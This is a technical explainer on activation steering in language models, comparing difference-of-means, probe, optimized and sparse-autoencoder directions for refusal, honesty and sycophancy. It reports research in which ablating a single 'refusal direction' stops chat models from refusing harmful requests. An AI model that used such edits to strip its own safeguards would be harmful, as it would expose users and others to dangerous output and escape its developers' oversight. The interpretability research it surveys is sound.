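# Steering Directions from Contrasts, Probes and Dictionary Features: Do They Target the Same Behavior?

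## What a steering direction is and how two of them can be the same

Activation steering changes how a language model behaves as it runs by adding a vector to the numbers the model computes at one of its layers. It doesn't change the weights or require extra instructions in the prompt. With the right vector, a chat model will refuse to list the health benefits of yoga on the ground that yoga could be dangerous.

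Researchers can find such a vector by subtracting one average activation from another, taking the weights of a trained classifier, or picking an entry from a dictionary of features that a separate network has learned. Each method can produce a vector called "the refusal direction" or "the honesty direction". But vectors with the same name often point in quite different directions, and the shared name is weak evidence that they target the same behavior.

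The practice dates mostly from 2023 and 2024, though Subramani and colleagues used gradient descent in 2022 to search for vectors that made a frozen model write a chosen sentence. Instead of searching, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, subtracted activations on the prompt "Hate" from activations on the prompt "Love" and got a vector that turned a hostile completion into an affectionate one. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged over many prompt pairs and tested seven behaviors, including refusal and sycophancy. Refusal became the standard test case after Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters. In each model, they found one direction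 that stopped it from refusing harmful requests when removed and made it refuse harmless ones when added. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared the competing methods on the same concepts and found that the dictionary method performed worse than the difference of averages.

### The residual stream and two ways to edit it

A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, splits text into tokens (words or word fragments) and keeps a vector of d numbers, called the residual stream, for each token position. In GPT-2 XL, d is 1,600; in Gemma 2 2B, it is 2,304. The stream starts as the token's embedding, which is a learned vector. Each layer computes an attention output, which brings in information from other positions, and a feed-forward output, and adds both to the stream. After the last layer, the model converts the result into probabilities for the next token.

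Each layer adds to the residual stream rather than overwriting it, so a vector added at layer 15 is still part of the sum at layer 16 and can affect all later computation.

Write h for the residual stream activation at one layer and one position, and v for a steering direction. Addition replaces h with

h + αv,

where the number α sets the steering strength. A positive α pushes towards the property, a negative α away from it. Practice varies on where to do this. Arditi and colleagues add their vector at a single layer and at every token position, while Panickssery and colleagues leave the user's prompt alone and steer only the tokens after it.

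Directional ablation replaces h with

h − (v̂·h)v̂,

where v̂ is v scaled to length 1. The dot product v̂·h measures how far the activation extends along the direction, and the formula takes away exactly that much. Suppose the stream had two dimensions, with h = (3, 4) and v̂ = (1, 0). Addition with α = 2 gives (5, 4). Ablation gives (0, 4). Had h been (0, 4) to begin with, ablation would have changed nothing, while addition would still have moved it by 2. Arditi and colleagues ablate at every layer and every position, so that no layer can write the direction back into the stream.

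Addition therefore tests whether a direction is enough to produce a behavior, while ablation tests whether the behavior depends on it. Addition also takes more tuning. Dang and Ngo (2026) point out in *Selective Steering* that ablation is all or nothing, while addition needs a carefully chosen coefficient and is sensitive to the length of activations, which varies considerably from layer to layer. Activation length also varies between models. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) steered with refusal directions of length 1 and settled on α = 100 for Gemma 2 9B but α = 2.5 for Llama 3 8B. A value of α is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the typical length of the activations it acts on.

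### Where the directions come from

Refusal is a convenient running example. The data consist of a set of harmful requests, which the model normally refuses, and a set of harmless ones, which it normally answers. Arditi and colleagues used 128 of each.

A difference-of-means direction is the simplest to compute. The model is run on harmful and harmless requests, and its activations are recorded at the tokens between the request and the reply. The activations are averaged within each set, and the harmless average is subtracted from the harmful one. This gives one candidate vector for every combination of layer and token position. Arditi and colleagues tested the candidates on 32 further requests of each type and kept the vector that best removed refusal when ablated and best induced it when added, with little other change. Even this simple method therefore uses the model's behavior to select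 a vector. Panickssery and colleagues' version, contrastive activation addition, uses more closely matched pairs. Each pair contains the same multiple-choice question twice, ending once with the letter of the answer that shows the behavior and once with the letter of the other answer, so everything except the letter cancels in the subtraction.

A probe direction starts from the same recorded activations. It is the weight vector w of a linear classifier trained to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The classifier turns the score w·h into a probability, and training adjusts w until the probabilities match the labels as well as they can. Training optimizes only the separation of the two sets, which depends on how activations scatter within each set as well as on the difference of means, so w generally does not line up with that difference. Training does not test the effect of adding w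 back to the stream. Wu and colleagues grade methods separately on detecting a concept and on steering towards it, and a method can do well on one and poorly on the other.

Dictionary features come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that learns to reconstruct each activation from a few active entries of a large dictionary. Each entry has a decoder direction, the vector it contributes to the residual stream. The SAE is trained without labels, so researchers have to find the entries related to refusal afterwards. Joad and colleagues counted how often each entry was active on prompts that the model rightly refused and how often on benign prompts that it answered. They averaged the decoder directions of the ten entries with the widest gap to get one steering direction. Other researchers steer with a single entry.

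Optimized directions are a fourth kind. Gradient descent adjusts a vector until adding it makes the model as likely as possible to produce the desired responses, which for refusal would be refusals. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) trained one vector this way and another on pairs of responses that differ only in whether they express the concept, so that the vector learns to favor one response over the other.

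### Cosine similarity and what counts as high

The usual way to compare two directions is cosine similarity, the dot product of the vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It ranges from 1 (same direction) through 0 (perpendicular) to −1 (opposite). It does not depend on the vectors' lengths, so steering strength does not affect it.

Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are usually close to perpendicular, unlike in two or three dimensions. If both have length 1 and we rotate the space so that one lies along the first axis, the cosine between them is the first coordinate of the other. The squares of that direction's d coordinates sum to 1, and since no axis is special, each square averages 1/d. The typical size of the cosine is therefore 1/√d, which is 1/48, or about 0.02, for d = 2,304. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026)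 gives a range of 0.016 to 0.020 for models with d between 2,560 and 4,096.

A cosine of 0.3 in Gemma 2 2B is thus more than fourteen standard deviations above chance. But the two directions are still about 73 degrees apart, and one accounts for only 9 percent of the other's squared length. Most disagreements over whether two methods "find the same direction" concern cosines in this middle range, where researchers can truthfully describe the directions as far more similar than chance or as far from identical, and leave very different impressions.

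The figure of 1/√d needs a caveat. It assumes vectors that spread evenly over all d dimensions, and activations don't. If most of their variation fell within, say, 100 dimensions, unrelated directions built from them would show cosines of around 0.1 by accident, and 0.3 would be much less impressive. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) deals with this by whitening, which discounts the dimensions in which activations vary most. With Σ for the covariance matrix of the activations, the whitened cosine of u and v is

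uᵀΣ⁻¹v / √(uᵀΣ⁻¹u · vᵀΣ⁻¹v).

A cruder check is to shuffle the labels and compute the direction again with the same method. The steering benchmark in *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) includes a similar control, the difference of means between two random halves of the training examples. The cosines between such vectors and a real direction would give a chance level that accounts for how the data are distributed.

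Each direction is also estimated from a finite sample, so two estimates of the same direction will not reach a similarity of 1, and how close they come depends on the data. In the work on chain-of-thought faithfulness, vectors for the same cue in Gemma 3 12B, built from different question sets, had similarities of 0.72 to 0.91, while a vector from a very early layer agreed with none of them. The ceiling was lower in *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026), which examines emotion directions in a speech model, each built once from half of the ten speakers and once from the other half. The two estimates of "angry" had a similarity of 0.65, while "angry" and "surprise" had a similarity of 0.60, so the method can barely tell the two emotions apart. The emotions with such small gaps were the ones that failed to reach their own target in steering.

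### Four tests of sameness

"The same direction" can mean at least four things, and papers slide between them.

1. Same geometry: the cosine is high, judged against both the chance level and the ceiling, for directions from the same layer.
2. Same behavioral effect: at comparable strength, the two directions change the intended behavior by the same amount on the same prompts.
3. Same internal pathway: the effect travels through the same later components of the model.
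4. Same side effects: whatever else changes (fluency, accuracy, refusals of harmless requests) changes alike.

Two directions can point almost the same way and still have different side effects. For example, if two refusal directions have a cosine of 0.95, the second still has a component perpendicular to the first, with 31 percent of the second's length. If that component happened to push the model towards French, the effect would go unnoticed at low strength, but at high strength the second direction would produce refusals in French while the first still produced them in English.

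Conversely, two vectors can have a low cosine and the same effect. Suppose each of two unit vectors is the sum of a shared part s, which affects the later layers, and a private part, which does not, with all the parts perpendicular to one another. The cosine between the vectors is then the squared length of s. If the cosine is 0.3, s has a length of √0.3, or about 0.55, so it is more than half as long as each full vector. At equal strength, the two vectors steer identically.

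Steering vectors that point in different directions may have similar effects in practice. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, compared difference-of-means vectors with the main axis of variation in the same activations, for five traits in two models. The cosines ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet the two vectors' effects never differed by more than 0.27 standard deviations. However, vectors that point in partly opposite directions, like the pair at −0.54, may have similar effects only because both have very little effect. The comparison therefore needs the unsteered model as a baseline, to show that each vector changed the behavior.

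Whether two directions look interchangeable also depends on whether they are added or ablated. Joad and colleagues built directions for eleven kinds of refusal and non-compliance, with typical cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 between them. Adding any of them raised refusals in much the same way. Ablating the safety direction suppressed refusals on safety grounds, but the model still declined some 30 to 50 percent of requests in other categories, such as those too incomplete to answer.

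Two vectors can also produce the same behavior through different mechanisms. Suppose one vector makes a model treat a cake recipe as dangerous, which triggers its usual refusal, while another produces the refusal directly without changing how the model assesses the recipe. The model refuses in both cases, but only with the first vector would it output "yes" when asked whether the recipe was harmful. Some evidence supports this distinction. Zhao and colleagues, whose 2025 work *Minionese* (2026) reviews, extracted a harmfulness direction at the tokens of the request and a refusal direction at the tokens after it, and showed that the two act separately. A contrast between harmful and harmless requests may well capture both directions.

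To test for a shared pathway, Cheng and colleagues compared a steered run with an unsteered one and scored each connection between the model's components by how much of the steering effect it carried. The highest-scoring connections form a circuit. About a tenth of the connections recovered 85 percent of the effect. They then took the circuit found with one vector and let a different vector act only through that circuit. This worked for every pairing of a difference-of-means vector and two optimized ones, although the cosines between the vectors were only 0.10 to 0.42. Random circuits of twice the size recovered less than a tenth of the effect. This is good evidence that vectors with modest cosine similarity can act through the same circuit, though only for refusal and at one layer per model. It doesn't show whether the vectors have the same side effects, since a circuit that accounts for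 refusals may not account for how the rest of the vector affects other tasks, such as solving a math problem.

The basic measure of a side effect is the steered model's score minus the unsteered model's score on the same prompts. Yang and colleagues measure this difference for fluency, knowledge, mathematics, instruction following, social bias, jailbreak and refusal behavior, and truthfulness. Two directions are the same in this sense if their differences match on every measure, which is a much stricter requirement than an equal refusal rate.

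### How researchers score refusal, honesty and sycophancy

Three of the four tests depend on measuring behavior, and the measures are rougher than the vector arithmetic.

Refusal is the easiest behavior to score. Arditi and colleagues search the reply for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI". This catches memorized refusals but doesn't show whether a reply without such a phrase is coherent or harmful, so they also use a safety classifier, Llama Guard 2, to assess the content. Joad and colleagues use WildGuard, a model that classifies replies as refusals or compliance, and report over-refusal of benign prompts as well as refusal of harmful ones. Both numbers are necessary because a vector that makes the model refuse everything gets a perfect score on harmful requests.

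Honesty is harder to measure, because the common benchmarks test whether answers are true. TruthfulQA, the most familiar, consists of questions on which people often hold false beliefs. A model does badly if it repeats those beliefs, whether it sincerely holds them or knows better and lies. Some measures are even less direct, such as Venkatesh and Kurapath's use of a general-purpose text classifier, which can detect little more than how truthful an answer sounds.

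For sycophancy, researchers typically give the model a question in which the user states a view, and count the answers that agree with it. Panickssery and colleagues measured the probability that the model gives to the agreeing option in multiple-choice questions, and also had GPT-4 rate free-form answers. In Llama 2 13B Chat, adding the sycophancy vector slightly lowered the average probability of the sycophantic option, from 0.63 to 0.60, when it was meant to raise it. In the smaller 7B model, adding the vector raised the free-form rating from 0.58 to 1.26. The comparison isn't clean because the models differ, but anyone who saw only the multiple-choice result would have concluded that the vector did nothing. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) have GPT-4.1 grade each answer against a rubric written for the trait, with separate grades for coherence and relevance.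 Trait scores rose with steering strength, peaked and then fell, while coherence and relevance only fell, so a test at a single strength can compare one vector near its peak with another well past it.

Each of the three labels also covers more than one behavior. Joad and colleagues' category of refusal includes declining dangerous requests, tasks the model has no means to do, and questions that lack essential information. Honesty can mean not lying, being right, or admitting ignorance. A sycophantic model may echo a user's politics, praise a bad essay, or abandon a correct answer under pressure, and a model that does one of these may not do the others. The labels also overlap. Panickssery and colleagues found that subtracting the sycophancy vector slightly improved scores on TruthfulQA. When a probe from one paper and a difference of means from another have a low cosine, the cause may be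 the difference in method, or the two research groups may have collected examples of different behaviors under one name. To rule out the second explanation, one has to build both directions from the same prompts, at the same layer and token position.

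## Why a probe and a difference of means point different ways

A probe direction usually differs from a difference-of-means direction, even when both come from the same prompts, layer and token position, because the probe's training also depends on how the activations scatter around the two averages.

### The best classifier takes the scatter into account

Let Δ be the difference of means between the two groups of examples, and suppose that both groups scatter around their averages with the same covariance matrix Σ. Its diagonal entries are the variances of the coordinates, and its other entries show how pairs of coordinates vary together. The two groups' average probe scores w·h then differ by w·Δ, and the scores within each group have variance wᵀΣw. A good probe makes the gap large relative to the spread, so w should maximize

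(w·Δ)² / (wᵀΣw).

To find the maximum, rescale the space by Σ^(−1/2), which makes the scatter equally wide in every direction. No direction is now noisier than another, so the best one runs straight from one average to the other, along Σ^(−1/2)Δ. Expressing the same score in the original coordinates applies Σ^(−1/2) a second time, which gives

w ∝ Σ⁻¹Δ.

This is Fisher's linear discriminant. If the scatter is Gaussian, no other score separates the groups better. In that case, logistic regression, the usual way to train a probe, approaches the same direction as the amount of data grows.

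The probe and the difference of means point the same way only if Σ⁻¹Δ is a multiple of Δ, so Δ must be an eigenvector of Σ, a vector that Σ scales without turning. The simplest case is scatter that is equally wide in all directions, as Braun (2025) points out in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. There is little reason to expect either condition in a residual stream with thousands of correlated dimensions.

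A two-dimensional example shows how far apart the two directions can be. Take Δ = (2, 0) and Σ = [[4, 1.8], [1.8, 1]], so the group means differ by 2 in the first coordinate and are equal in the second. The inverse of Σ is [[1, −1.8], [−1.8, 4]] divided by 0.76, so the probe direction Σ⁻¹Δ is proportional to (1, −1.8). The probe therefore gives its larger weight to the coordinate in which the means are equal. Its cosine similarity with Δ is 1/√(1 + 1.8²), or 0.49, which is an angle of 61 degrees.

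That weight is useful because the second coordinate helps predict the noise in the first. Within either group, the two have a correlation of 0.9, and each extra unit of the second comes with 1.8 extra units of the first on average. Subtracting 1.8 times the second coordinate therefore reduces the variance of the score from 4 to 0.76 and leaves the gap of 2 unchanged. With Gaussian scatter and groups of equal size, accuracy rises from 69 percent along Δ to 87 percent along the probe.

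### Reading a property and writing it

The probe is thus better for detecting the property in the activations, but steering changes the activations. A push of length 1 along the probe direction moves the first coordinate by 0.49 and the second by −0.87. If the later layers depend only on the first coordinate, this push has half the effect of an equally long push along Δ. Moving the coordinates in opposite directions also shifts the activation towards combinations that the model seldom produces, because the two normally rise and fall together.

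Directional ablation has the same problem. Removing the component along Δ makes the two averages identical, and no linear classifier can then do better than a constant guess. Removing the component along the probe direction instead leaves the averages 1.75 apart, which is most of the original difference.

Neuroscientists encountered this confusion earlier. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, distinguish filters, which are weights for extracting a signal from recordings, from patterns, which show how strongly the signal appears in each channel. Suppose one electrode picks up a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and another picks up only the heartbeat. The best filter is (1, −1), because subtraction recovers the brain signal, but the pattern is (1, 0), because only the first electrode picks it up. They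 warn that a surgeon who mistook the filter for a map of the brain could cut in the wrong place.

Haufe and colleagues also proved that multiplying a filter by the covariance matrix of the data gives the corresponding pattern, up to scale. In the example above, Σ times (1, −1.8) is (0.76, 0), which points along Δ. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) shows that, in general, the pattern for the best linear classifier is the difference of means. A probe and a difference of means may therefore be the filter and the pattern of one signal, so a low cosine between them is not evidence that they concern different properties.

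A pattern shows where a signal appears in the activations, but the model may not use that signal. In a 2023 blog post for the research group EleutherAI, Belrose gave an argument for the difference of means that doesn't require knowing what the model uses. Suppose the later layers depend on some linear readout of the property, β·h plus a constant, with β unknown. Adding a vector u of length 1 changes the readout by β·u. If we knew β, the best u would point along β.

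Belrose assumes only that the readout predicts the labels better than a constant guess, as measured by a convex loss function that never increases when a score moves towards the correct label. β·Δ must then be positive, because a readout whose average is no higher on the positive examples than on the negative ones cannot beat a constant. A push along Δ therefore always moves the readout the right way, whereas every other direction moves some permitted readout the wrong way. In the example, β = (1, 3) is permitted because β·Δ = 2, but adding the probe direction (1, −1.8) changes that readout by 1 − 5.4 = −4.4, which is the wrong way. A later EleutherAI post gives a similar result for erasing a concept.

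This guarantee covers the worst case, which may be far from what a trained model does. A readout with β = (1, 3) would classify only 58 percent of the examples correctly. The model may well have learned to cancel correlated noise as a probe does, in which case β would lie near Σ⁻¹Δ and the probe would be the better steering direction. The argument also depends on the readout being linear. It guarantees the sign of the effect but not its size, and it doesn't cover side effects. Which direction steers better therefore depends on how the later layers use the activations, which has to be tested empirically.

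### Regularization connects the two methods

In practice, researchers have to estimate Σ, usually from fewer examples than there are dimensions. The 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests in Arditi and colleagues' refusal work, for instance, can show scatter in at most 254 of the thousands of dimensions, so the estimated matrix has no inverse. The standard remedy is a ridge penalty, which adds a number λ to every diagonal entry before inverting:

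w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δ,

where I is the identity matrix. As λ grows, λI swamps Σ and the probe turns towards Δ. In the two-dimensional example, λ = 1 gives a direction proportional to (2, −1.8), with a cosine of 0.74 to Δ, and λ = 10 gives (11, −1.8), with a cosine of 0.99. The best classifier and the difference of means are thus the two ends of one continuous family. Ridge regression on labels of 0 and 1 produces the same family.

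Sadeghi and Becker tested directions from this family in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, for the sentiment of reviews and the truth of answers. They expressed λ as a multiple of τ, the average within-group variance per dimension. To compare steering fairly, they set each direction's strength so that it changed the model's next-token predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount.

Detection worked best near λ = τ, where a random positive example outscored a random negative one 96 to 98 percent of the time, compared with 60 to 89 percent for the difference of means. Steering worked best between 10τ and 316τ, much closer to Δ. The best steering direction lay further towards Δ than the best probe in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and property, with ten layers tested in each model. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for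 Improved Language Model Steering*, did not test intermediate directions but found a similar tendency, with the difference of means beating a linear probe on four of six concepts in Llama 3.1 8B.

How much weaker a probe is than a difference of means as a steering direction depends on the texts used to build them. Sadeghi and Becker first built sentiment directions from long review excerpts and steered on short openings of reviews followed by a fixed phrase. The direction at λ = τ then had 76 to 100 percent of the effect of Δ. When they built the directions from the steering prompts themselves, its relative effect fell to 22 to 54 percent, which widened the gap between the two methods but did not change their ranking.

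Geometry explains most of the loss. The directions at the probe end had cosines of only 0.25 to 0.46 with Δ, and the limit on disturbance allowed them to be 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong. If only the component along Δ changes behavior, one can predict the whole steering curve from these two quantities, and the predictions correlated with the measurements at 0.91 or better in every case. The predictions were too low for sentiment in Llama and Qwen, where part of the push perpendicular to Δ also steered. In Gemma, a large component of Δ helped neither detection nor steering, so the difference of means can include much that is unrelated to the property.

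### Testing regression probes by intervention

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, examine what goes wrong at the unregularized end. They study probes that predict a number, such as a year, rather than a class. If one describes the activations by their principal components, the perpendicular axes along which they vary independently, the regression splits into a separate problem for each axis. The weight on an axis is

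cov / (variance + λ/n),

where cov is the covariance between the activation's coordinate on that axis and the target, the variance is that of the coordinate, and n is the number of examples. Ordinary least squares, the unregularized method, sets λ to 0.

In a finite sample of size n, even an axis unrelated to the target has a small covariance with it. The typical size is σ_v σ_f/√n, where σ_v and σ_f are the standard deviations of the coordinate along that axis and of the target. Least squares divides this covariance by σ_v², so the weight on an unrelated axis is about σ_f/(σ_v√n), which grows without limit as σ_v approaches zero.

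In a dataset of 8,000 examples whose target has standard deviation 1, least squares gives a weight of 0.25 to an informative axis with standard deviation 2 and a correlation of 0.5 with the target. It gives a larger weight, about 1.1, to a noise axis with standard deviation 0.01 and only chance covariance with the target. A ridge penalty of λ = 10,000 reduces the first weight to 0.19 and the second to about 0.00009.

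To test whether such weights matter for steering, Emneby and colleagues needed tasks in which they knew the correct output after an intervention. The first used a four-layer transformer that Shai and colleagues had trained on sequences from a random process with three hidden states. The best prediction of the next symbol depends on the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far, and one can compute both exactly. Emneby and colleagues fitted probes to these probabilities on every sequence of up to eight symbols. They then edited the activations so that the probe would output a chosen set of probabilities, and compared the model's prediction with the correct one for those probabilities.

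The second task used Llama-2-7B and the birth years of people born between 1900 and 1999. The prompt was a person's name followed by "was born in 19", so the next digit gave the decade. The probe predicted the year from the activation at layer 8, at the last token of the name. For pairs of people, the intervention replaced the first person's component along the probe direction with the second person's. If the model uses that direction for birth years, its prediction should move to the second person's decade. The intervention loss is the mean squared difference, in decades, between the prediction and that target.

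They used distributed alignment search as a reference, which finds a direction by gradient descent on the outcomes of these same interventions. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) explains that such a control helps show whether steering fails because the direction was badly constructed or because steering by addition is limited in general.

| Task and direction | Prediction error of readout | Intervention loss | Variance along direction | Angle to trained direction |
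|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy: least squares | 0.00009 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 | 89.8° |
| Toy: ridge | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 | 28.9° |
| Toy: trained on interventions | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 | 0° |
| Llama: least squares | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.02 | 84.7° |
| Llama: ridge | 0.25 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26.3° |
| Llama: trained on interventions | 0.69 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 0° |

(In the toy task each method yields a plane instead of a single direction, because the three probabilities sum to 1, and the angle is the larger of the two between the planes.)

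On both tasks, the least-squares probe predicted the target most accurately but had almost no effect when used to intervene. On Llama, its loss was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. The ridge probe cut the loss to 7.1, close to the 6.4 of the direction trained for intervention. Its cosine with that direction was 0.90 (an angle of 26.3 degrees), compared with 0.09 for least squares. Every ridge probe was trained only to predict the target, and the intervention results were used to choose λ from about a dozen candidates. It is therefore striking that one of these probes came so close to a direction trained without regard to prediction.

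The ridge probe did not succeed simply by following the largest variance. In Llama, the ridge direction gave little weight to the top principal component, whose variance of 25,570 was about 6,700 times the variance along the ridge direction. Emneby and colleagues also checked whether the least-squares probe combined axes that were useless individually but effective together. They ran the intervention-trained search within the 100 axes that the Llama probe weighted most heavily and found no direction that had an effect.

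Testing a probe on new examples catches this failure only some of the time. With an 80/20 split, the Llama least-squares probe's error rose from 0.05 on the training examples to 0.38 on the held-out ones, while the ridge probe's error barely changed. But on the toy task, the least-squares probe predicted held-out sequences about ten times more accurately than the ridge probe, and intervening with it still had no effect. The main toy experiment covers every possible sequence, so sampling noise can't be the cause there. A single axis with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ accounted for 91.5 percent of the least-squares probe's squared weight. Rounding error could plausibly produce variation that small, but Emneby and colleagues don't establish why it covaries with the target.

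Apart from those two checks, all the probe results come from fitting and evaluating on the full datasets, with no train/test split. The only real language model tested dates from 2023, and neither task involves refusal, honesty, sycophancy or any other safety behavior. Even the best direction only about halved the intervention loss on birth years. The theory explains why an unregularized regression probe should steer badly, but it doesn't guarantee that a regularized one will steer well.

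More regularization is not always better. In Llama, the ridge direction turned towards the trained one as λ grew and then away from it again. At very large λ, the weight on each axis is proportional to its covariance with the target, which for two classes gives the difference of means. The formula for chance covariance suggests that noise on high-variance axes can spoil this direction, just as noise on low-variance axes spoils an unregularized probe. On an axis as variable as Llama's top component, with a standard deviation of 160, chance alone would produce a covariance of about 1.8 across 8,000 examples, compared with only 1 for the informative axis in the numerical example. These two weaknesses may be why directions between the unregularized probe and the difference of means sometimes steer best.

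Common practice doesn't reflect this. *RAPTOR* (2026) proposes ridge-penalized logistic probes for steering but tunes the penalty for validation accuracy, which, judging by Sadeghi and Becker's measurements, would often leave the probe direction too far from Δ. *Molecules Meet Language* (2026), which steers chemical properties in a generative model of molecules, goes further and uses unregularized regression for steering, treating ridge as a tool for prediction. Omitting the penalty may do less harm there because the model is a variational autoencoder. Training pushes its internal variables towards equal variance and no correlation, so there should be fewer axes with very low variance, along which noise can distort the regression direction.

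### Logistic probes and early stopping

Most probes for safety-related properties use logistic regression, but Emneby and colleagues leave a logistic version of their theory to future work. Known statistical results suggest that a logistic probe's direction depends just as much on its training.

When there are more dimensions than examples, a linear classifier can usually separate the training examples perfectly. Unpenalized logistic regression then has no finite solution, because scaling up weights that separate the examples always reduces the loss. Under gradient descent, the weights grow without bound while their direction approaches the maximum-margin direction, which leaves the widest gap between the closest examples of the two groups. That direction depends on a few examples near the boundary, so it need not resemble either Σ⁻¹Δ or Δ.

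If the weights start at zero and the groups are equally large, every example has the same influence on the first step of plain gradient descent, so that step points exactly along the difference of means. The probe turns away from Δ only as training continues. Stopping early should therefore act much like a ridge penalty. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, match each stopping time with a penalty strength and prove that the two resulting weight vectors differ in length by a factor between 0.585 and 3.415 and in direction by at most 45 degrees. In a simulation with 2,000 dimensions and 1,000 examples, the classifier predicted new data well at a suitable stopping point and got worse as it went on to fit every training example.

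A bound of 45 degrees allows a cosine as low as 0.71, so it is too loose to determine where an early-stopped probe lies between the two ends. *Gradient descent follows the regularization path for general losses* (2020) proves that very long training and a very weak penalty lead to the same direction whenever either converges to one, but it does not resolve the case of aggressive early stopping. These results also concern only prediction. Emneby and colleagues showed for regression that choosing the penalty by intervention brings the probe close to a direction trained to steer, but nobody has yet shown this for logistic probes.

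The same penalty can also have very different effects in different models. In Sadeghi and Becker's measurements, the average variance τ was about 0.01 in Llama and between 4,000 and 7,000 in Gemma. In their family of directions, λ = 1 would therefore be about 100 times τ in Llama, giving a vector close to the difference of means, and less than 1/4,000 of τ in Gemma, giving a nearly unregularized probe. If a paper reports a low cosine between a probe and a difference of means without stating the penalty, the activation scale and the stopping rule, the low cosine may reflect the training settings more than the model.

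## How dictionary features relate to the other directions

Probes and differences of means use labels to specify the target behavior. An SAE learns its dictionary without labels, so the behavior is specified only when someone chooses which features to steer with. A poor choice can make a good dictionary look useless for steering.

### How an SAE learns its dictionary

Researchers run the model on a large body of ordinary text and record the activations h at one layer. The SAE converts each activation into a much longer list of numbers, z, and then converts z back into an approximation of the activation, ĥ:

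z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The first line is the encoder. For each feature i, it takes the dot product of h with one row of W_enc, adds a bias, and applies the function σ, which turns negative results into zero. The result, z_i, is how active the feature is. The second line is the decoder. It multiplies each feature's decoder direction e_i, a column of W_dec, by z_i, then adds up the results and a constant. Published SAEs for Gemma 2 2B turn the 2,304 numbers in h into 16,384 or 65,536 feature activations, nearly all of them zero.

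Training adjusts the matrices and biases to minimize a loss, which Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, write in the general form

‖h − ĥ‖² + γR(z).

The first term is the reconstruction error. R(z) penalizes feature activity, for example by summing the z_i, and γ scales the penalty. Some SAEs instead keep only the k most active features. Some such limit is necessary because a dictionary with more entries than dimensions could otherwise reconstruct every activation in infinitely many ways.

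Neither term of the loss depends on what the model writes. Learning a direction that adds little to the activations in the training text does little to reduce the loss, even if that direction strongly affects the model's replies. The blog post *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* cites a 2024 example in which Kissane and colleagues trained SAEs on a chat model's activations using pretraining text and did not find the model's refusal direction.

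Each dictionary feature has an encoder row, which reads the feature from the hidden state h, and a decoder direction, which writes it back. For fixed feature activations z, the decoder that minimizes the squared error is the regression of h on z, which is essentially how Haufe and colleagues turn filters into patterns. The encoder rows are therefore filters, and the decoder directions, which researchers use for steering, are patterns.

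### Choosing a feature

The easiest way to choose a feature is by its label. The website Neuronpedia shows the passages on which each feature is most active, along with a label, which is a short description that a language model wrote from those passages. The label summarizes when the feature is active, which may differ from the effect of adding its decoder direction. *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* (Chalnev, Siu and Conmy, 2024) describes a feature in Gemma 2 2B that is active on the names of months. Steering with it makes the model write the digits of years. The feature is active only on months that follow a day, as in "1st of January", where a year often comes next.

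*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) tested a similar gap for features that activate most strongly on passages containing disclaimers such as "as an AI, I don't have feelings". Adding such a feature while Qwen3 1.7B answered questions about its identity cut the disclaimer rate from 87.5 to 34.4 percent, the opposite of what the label suggests. The model wrote about "deep contemplation" instead. However, only 12 of 96 replies were free of heavy repetition, so the model was partly breaking down.

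A feature in Gemma 2 2B gives cleaner evidence. Subtracting it reduced disclaimers from 97 to 61 percent, as its label would predict, but also made the model speak as "we" in every reply, up from 6 percent. About 89 percent of these replies showed no sign of repetition. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened the 50 top-ranked features in Qwen and did not find another such coherent switch, which they attribute to Qwen's text degenerating at the strengths that change its style. The screen is therefore weak evidence of how common such features are.

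Statistical selection compares activity on two sets of prompts. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) subtracts the share of neutral prompts on which a feature is active from the share of task prompts on which it is active, and keeps the 300 features with the largest difference. This ignores how active a feature is. For their denoising method, Zhao and colleagues use a discriminative score that takes this into account:

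s = |z̄⁺ − z̄⁻| / (σ₊² + σ₋²),

where z̄⁺ and z̄⁻ are the feature's average activity on positive and negative examples, and σ₊² and σ₋² are the variances. The score is high when the averages are far apart and the scatter is small, much like the criterion for a good probe, but applied to one feature at a time. Both scores need the same kind of contrasting examples as a difference of means, so steering with features chosen this way is supervised even though the dictionary is not.

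The remaining approach is to try each feature and look at the output. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) first multiply a feature's decoder direction by the matrix that turns the model's last activations into token scores. This gives the 20 tokens that the feature should make more likely. They then amplify the feature strongly while the model processes the neutral prompt "In my experience," and the feature's output score measures whether any of those tokens becomes likely. Its input score is the share of its most strongly activating tokens that are among the same 20.

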